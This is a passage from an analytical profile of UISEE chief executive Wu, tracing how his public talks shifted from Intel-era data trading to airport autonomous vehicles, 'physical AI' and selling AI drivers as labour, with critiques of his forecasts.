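Wu is UISEE's chairman and chief executive. He also leads its research and development team, which had 227 members at the end of 2025, and chairs the board's nomination and strategic committees. According to 齐, he is the legal representative of several subsidiaries, including those in Chongqing, Wuhan and Shanghai.

Hong Kong's corporate governance code recommends that different people serve as chairman and chief executive, so that the board can supervise management independently. UISEE acknowledges that Wu holds both posts. It says this is justified because he has directed both strategy and operations since the company began, and because three independent directors provide a sufficient check. Wu directly owned 14.98 percent of the shares after the listing. Together with Jiang, Zhou, Peng and the partnership that holds shares for staff, he controls 32.35 percent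 of the votes, and none of them may sell before 20 May 2027.

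## How the themes of Wu's public talks changed

Wu has held the same job since 2016, but much of what he says in public has changed since then, so his move from Intel can explain only part of the change.

### Data at Intel Labs China

The evidence for the Intel years comes from Wu's research brief and his colleagues' work, so it shows Intel Labs China's priorities more clearly than Wu's own arguments. Wu had led research on data monetization, and his colleague Zhou Xin argued for a trade in data in *大数据分析和数据安全* (2014), a set of slides on data analysis and security.

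Zhou was interested in industries such as restaurants, clothing and retail, which had only begun to analyse their data. He noted that some sources yield 100 megabytes a year and others yield petabytes, each a billion megabytes. He concluded that companies would have to open, share and trade their data, presumably because a small business learns little from its own records. But it was often unclear who owned data and who had the right to use it, and the most valuable data could also be the most sensitive. Zhou's remedies included removing identifying details and homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data without decrypting it.

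Intel's research arm was also campaigning to help consumers capture more of the value of their personal information, as Regalado and Leber describe in *Intel Fuels a Rebellion Around Your Data*. Intel paid for programming contests and a website that compared Facebook to the oil company Exxon Mobil.

By 2026 Wu valued data for nearly the opposite reason. He told 国仁 that competition in driverless vehicles depends on proprietary data, and that UISEE has the industry's largest airport database. His new job explains this change better than the others. A chip maker benefits when many companies have data to process, while a small company benefits from data its rivals lack. The comparison is weaker because the 2014 argument was not Wu's own, though Zhou also moved from Intel to UISEE.

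### The forecast for Beijing

As a new founder, Wu talked mostly about what driverless cars would do for cities. In a June 2017 interview with Liu for business readers, he said traffic jams would disappear once half of all transport was driverless. He cited a McKinsey estimate that removing human error and emotion could cut road deaths by 90 percent. He also said a car might become a moving cinema, office or café.

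Wu's boldest forecast was that Beijing would have only 1 million private cars by 2026. Two million driverless taxis would run around the clock, with algorithms sending them where passengers needed them. Congestion would end, and unused parking spaces would become parkland. 田 places the forecast in the industry's early years but gives no date or occasion for it.

Beijing had 8.095 million motor vehicles in 2025, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). That total includes lorries, buses and company cars, but even if only half were private cars, there would be four times as many as Wu forecast. The city is still making room for more cars, with a quota of 180,000 new passenger-car plates for 2026, as Internet Info Agency reported in February. Another report from the agency describes plans for 20,000 new parking spaces in the central urban area.

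Wu's forecast for taxis was even further off. Pony.ai, one of China's main robotaxi companies, aimed to have more than 3,000 vehicles across all its cities in 2026, according to China Services Info's *Major autonomous driving players surpass 1,000-unit robotaxi fleet*. Wu's figure for Beijing alone was over 600 times as large. EVMagz reports that the ride-hailing company CaoCao plans to have 100,000 robotaxis by 2030, a twentieth of Wu's Beijing figure.

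Driver assistance did become common in Beijing, where 77.5 percent of new cars sold in the first half of 2026 had L2 systems, according to News18a's *L2 ADAS Penetration in Beijing New Cars Hits 77.5% in H1 2026* (2026). Autonomous shuttles also run regularly at both of the city's main airports and at several tourist attractions. These are much closer to the shuttles and sightseeing buses Wu was building in 2017 than to what he forecast.

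The forecast was wrong more about timing than about arithmetic. Each robotaxi that WeRide runs in Abu Dhabi receives about 15 to 20 ride requests a day. At that rate, 2 million taxis would receive 30 to 40 million requests a day, well over one for each of Beijing's roughly 22 million residents. A shared fleet could therefore plausibly replace many more private cars, which stand idle for most of the day.

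It is less clear that congestion would end. Traffic depends on how many vehicles are moving at once, and taxis also drive empty between passengers. Wu's prediction that congestion would end also conflicts with another he made in these years, that cars would double as offices and cinemas, because people would then have less reason to avoid long journeys at busy times.

Such optimism was common. 田 mentions the Japanese government's goal of large-scale automated driving on motorways by 2020 and Elon Musk's statement that Tesla would have a million robotaxis by the end of that year. Wu was more cautious about UISEE's own products, and by 2017 he was already arguing for slow vehicles on closed sites.

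### Physical AI, school and the decathlon

In 2026 Wu spoke as the head of a listed company, and he placed UISEE in a longer history. According to 田, he divided that history into three twenty-year eras: the PC era from 1976, the internet era from 1996 and the AI era from 2016 to 2036. Within the AI era, he distinguished systems that handle information, such as search engines and chatbots, from "physical AI", which includes self-driving vehicles and robots.

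The AI era begins in 2016, the year Wu founded UISEE. A better reason for the date is that AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players that March, but the equal length of the eras looks like a speaker's device. Nothing in the history of the PC or the internet shows that an era must last twenty years, so the scheme doesn't help predict what driverless vehicles will do by 2036.

The idea of physical AI is more substantial. In a keynote at Urumqi's airport in August 2026, marking 1.6 million driverless kilometres there, Wu said that a mistake "in bit space" can be redone, while a small one in the world of atoms may be catastrophic (葛, 2026, *驭势科技CEO谈机场无人驾驶*). The contrast is useful but too sharp, because software that transfers money or deletes records can also cause irreversible harm. CaoCao also describes itself as becoming a physical AI platform, so the term is not unique to Wu. Wu discussed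 the same theme at the FutureChina Global Forum in September, where Tan interviewed him for the Singapore broadcaster CNA (Tan, 2026, *UISEE Technology sees growing commercial demand for fully autonomous driving solutions*).

Wu explains the technology by comparing training methods with stages of human learning. Babies, he told 国仁, learn by reinforcement, trying things and finding out what works. Kindergarten children imitate, as a driving system does when developers train it on recordings of human drivers. Primary school corresponds to pre-training, in which a large model absorbs a large amount of general material. Adults have a "world model", an internal picture of how things behave that lets them predict what happens next. Wu wants to combine all of these within two to three years.

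The analogy illustrates that the methods can complement one another, so a company needn't choose only one. It describes childhood loosely, because babies also learn very early that dropped things fall. It is a poor guide to the order of training too, since developers often pre-train a model first and use reinforcement learning later.

Wu's talks also show how far AI has advanced since 2017, when he told Liu that a machine could not draw an analogy or reason about something it had never seen. He now says that airports need vision-language-action models, which connect camera images to general knowledge and then to a driving decision. Such a model might work out what the cones around an aircraft engine are for, while an ordinary recognition system would only detect an obstacle.

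Wu's best-known comparison of 2026 likens autonomous-driving companies to athletes. In 田's account, Waymo, which runs robotaxis on open roads, is the 100-metre champion because it has taken on the hardest technical problem. Tesla is the 200-metre champion. Its cars are still at L2 but drive all over the world, and could move straight to a higher level if they became safe enough. UISEE wants to be the decathlete, who may not win any single event but is strong in all ten. Wu said that after the listing UISEE no longer had to cut back its businesses to survive.

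The comparison is flawed because a decathlon adds up scores across events, whereas a port that needs driverless lorries will choose the best supplier of port lorries, regardless of how that supplier does at airports. Working in several markets helps only if work in one makes the product in another cheaper or better, as Wu says it does. So far, though, UISEE resembles a specialist that dominates one small market.

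Wu now expects these markets to open in almost the reverse of the order the Beijing forecast implied, with robotaxis and long-haul freight last. He told Cailian Press (2026), in *AI司机能否成为“新劳动力”？*, that driverless vehicles would probably change ports and logistics before they changed the private car. UISEE's heavy lorry, which is still in development, is meant to follow the same path, from ports to fixed freight routes and then to long-haul roads in general.

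### The AI driver as labour

Wu told 国仁 that the AI driver is "new labour" and not essentially a product. Customers would pay the AI driver's wages instead of a human driver's, by the vehicle, the kilometre or the hour. He is looking for places abroad where workers are scarce and expensive. He aims for 1 million AI drivers in five to ten years, each bringing in about US$10,000 a year, or US$10 billion in total. That is more than 200 times UISEE's 2025 revenue.

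葛 reports that at Urumqi's airport a diesel tractor cost about 2.2 yuan a kilometre to run and an electric driverless vehicle costs about 0.8. If each vehicle covers about 12,000 kilometres a year, as the fleet's total distance suggests, the saving is about 17,000 yuan (US$2,400) a year, partly from replacing diesel with electricity. A diesel tractor's running cost would be only about 26,000 yuan a year, too little to include its drivers' wages. A fee of US$10,000 would therefore have to come mostly out of wages, as Wu's description implies.

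This could still be a good deal where vehicles work around the clock. Yu Guizhen, founder of the mining-truck company Tage (踏歌智行), told a forum in September 2026 that one truck running day and night needs four drivers (Phoenix Finance, 2026, *踏歌智行余贵珍*). If an airport tractor needed as many, Wu's fee would be US$2,500 for each driver replaced, plus a share of the cost of remote staff. For a vehicle that works a single shift, the fee would have to compete with one driver's pay, which is much harder where wages are low.

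Wu admits that delivery is another obstacle. In 钛媒体's *当无人驾驶开始领“工资”，AI司机订阅能成为L4的新生意吗？*, he says that 100,000 AI drivers might be spread over 10,000 places, and that sending staff to each for two months would be "very painful". A single team would need more than 1,600 years. UISEE therefore wants a system that works out of the box and needs less on-site mapping. 钛媒体 considers the million-driver target more useful as a picture of the business model than as a forecast of results.

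Wu's remarks on working abroad point to the same difficulty. In June 2025, he said in *UISEE CEO bullish on China's autonomous driving* (Wang and Yuan, 2025) that "the result of globalization is localization", meaning that Chinese companies should work with local industry to solve problems. This may be wise, but every local adaptation makes it harder to sell one standard driver everywhere.

Calling the system labour also raises the question of what happens to current drivers. Yu answers that driverless trucks fill jobs that young people refuse and that middle-aged drivers will soon be unable to do. Open-pit mines are dusty, bitterly cold in winter and hours from the nearest city, and most of their drivers are over 50. In Yu's example, 100 trucks that used to need at least 400 drivers now need ten people in a control room.

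Wu makes a similar argument about labour shortages, and it is somewhat persuasive for airports. But a shortage at the present wage may mean that employers pay too little for unpleasant work, and automation removes the pressure to pay more. The argument also gets weaker as UISEE moves towards buses, street cleaning and taxis in cities where people want to live. Liu raised the effect on employment in the 2017 introduction, but the published interview did not return to it. In the 2026 interviews, Wu discusses employers' shortages and costs but not drivers who lose their jobs.

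### Safety and the limits of the record

In 2017 Wu presented safety as one of the benefits he promised society, but by 2026 he was treating it as a condition of doing business. In his Urumqi speech he said that at an airport, 99.9 points for safety equals zero. 葛 reports that the tractors there move up to 800 trailers on a busy day. If one movement in a thousand went wrong, there would be a failure on most such days.

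A driverless baggage tractor that stops for no reason delays some luggage, but one that strays onto a taxiway could hit an aircraft. Wu worries especially about vehicles straying, because aprons have no lane markings and aircraft taking off and landing disturb satellite positioning. Developers can reduce this risk by making vehicles slower and quicker to stop, but customers will accept this only up to a point. Wu told 钛媒体 that a large German airport had dropped a European supplier partly because the supplier's vehicles could travel at only 10 to 20 kilometres an hour, for safety reasons. Baggage tractors normally travel at about 25. Some airports' contracts now require driverless vehicles to finish each task within a set time.

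In 2017 Wu recommended low speed as a way to reach the market sooner, and said that UISEE could test all possible conditions on a closed site. Experience in Urumqi has also shown the limits of closed-site testing. Snowflakes appear as false points to lidar, the laser sensor that measures distances, and snow on the ground hides the road markings. The team gets only one chance each winter to collect data on extreme snowfall.

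UISEE's vehicles had driven more than 10.2 million kilometres without safety drivers by August 2026, according to Cailian Press. This is substantial operating experience, but deaths are rare even with human drivers, so the distance is far too short to test the estimate of 90 percent fewer deaths. Most of the sites where the vehicles operate are also quite unlike public roads.

These talks and interviews are about preventing accidents. Wu does not discuss who should pay after an accident, how a vehicle should choose between two harms, or the risks from advanced AI beyond vehicles. Journalists mostly asked about UISEE's business, and his silence on these subjects is not evidence of what he thinks about them.

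### Hardship and survival

Wu now talks about risk as someone who has been through a crisis. When he left Intel, he said that a cautious employee ought to seek out risk. In 2017 he compared start-ups to small steamboats, which can explore an unknown sea because they are "not afraid of capsizing", and large companies to expensive cruise ships. He meant that a small company loses little when an experiment fails.

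In August 2026 he told 国仁 that fewer than 5 percent of Chinese technology companies survive for five to ten years. He compared the successful founder to squirrel fish, a mandarin fish that is scored all over and deep-fried but still comes to the table with its head held high. He also told of a friend who turned back near the top of Muztagh Ata, in Xinjiang, because of altitude sickness. The friend drove away, but regretted it, drove 800 kilometres back and climbed slowly to the summit. Wu's advice for the worst times is to eat, sleep and stop complaining, because one can always think of something the next day.

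These stories suffer from survivorship bias. If Wu's 5 percent is right, many founders who failed must have been just as stubborn. UISEE also survived in large part because it dropped some businesses and because investors signed agreements in late 2020.

### How much the career change explains

Moving to UISEE clearly changed Wu's subject from data to vehicles, and it probably changed his view of what data is for. The move alone cannot explain why he sounds so different in 2026 than he did in 2017, because he was running UISEE in both years. But running the company taught him things he could hardly have learned at Intel Labs China. His remarks about late luggage and about staff stuck on site for two months come from dealing with customers, and the hardship stories come from 2020.

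Expectations also fell across the industry, which would have made a forecast like the one for Beijing embarrassing for anyone. They have since recovered for robotaxis, and Boston Consulting Group (2026), in *中国无人驾驶出租车上路*, judged that China's leading robotaxi companies were about to begin commercial operation at scale. Wu would now be moving robotaxis up his list if he were only following the industry's mood. He still puts them last, which suits a company whose strength is in airports and factories.

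Progress in AI explains most of the technical vocabulary in Wu's talks. He could not have recommended vision-language-action models in 2017, whatever his job. Other companies also use the commercial vocabulary, as Yu's defence of driverless trucks and CaoCao's use of "physical AI" show, and neither example depends on a career at Intel.

Wu also has an interest in promoting UISEE. Most of the quotations from August 2026 come from one company event and the interviews around it, so their agreement proves little. On 7 September UISEE joined Stock Connect, which lets mainland investors buy Hong Kong shares, and 东方财富网 carried Wu's remarks on the AI driver subscription the same day. The phrase "new labour" also makes UISEE's market sound bigger. The company dominates the market for driverless airport vehicles in Greater China, but that market is tiny, while the combined wages of the world's drivers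 are enormous. This doesn't make the idea wrong, but it helps explain why he now stresses it so much.

UISEE's 2016 business plan, which proposed an "AI driver" for all settings, is the best evidence of what has stayed the same. Wu still wants one AI driver for every kind of vehicle, and since at least 2017 he has said that closed sites are the place to start. His predictions and goals are still large round numbers set about ten years ahead. He once expected 2 million driverless taxis in Beijing alone, and he now hopes to have 1 million AI drivers worldwide.
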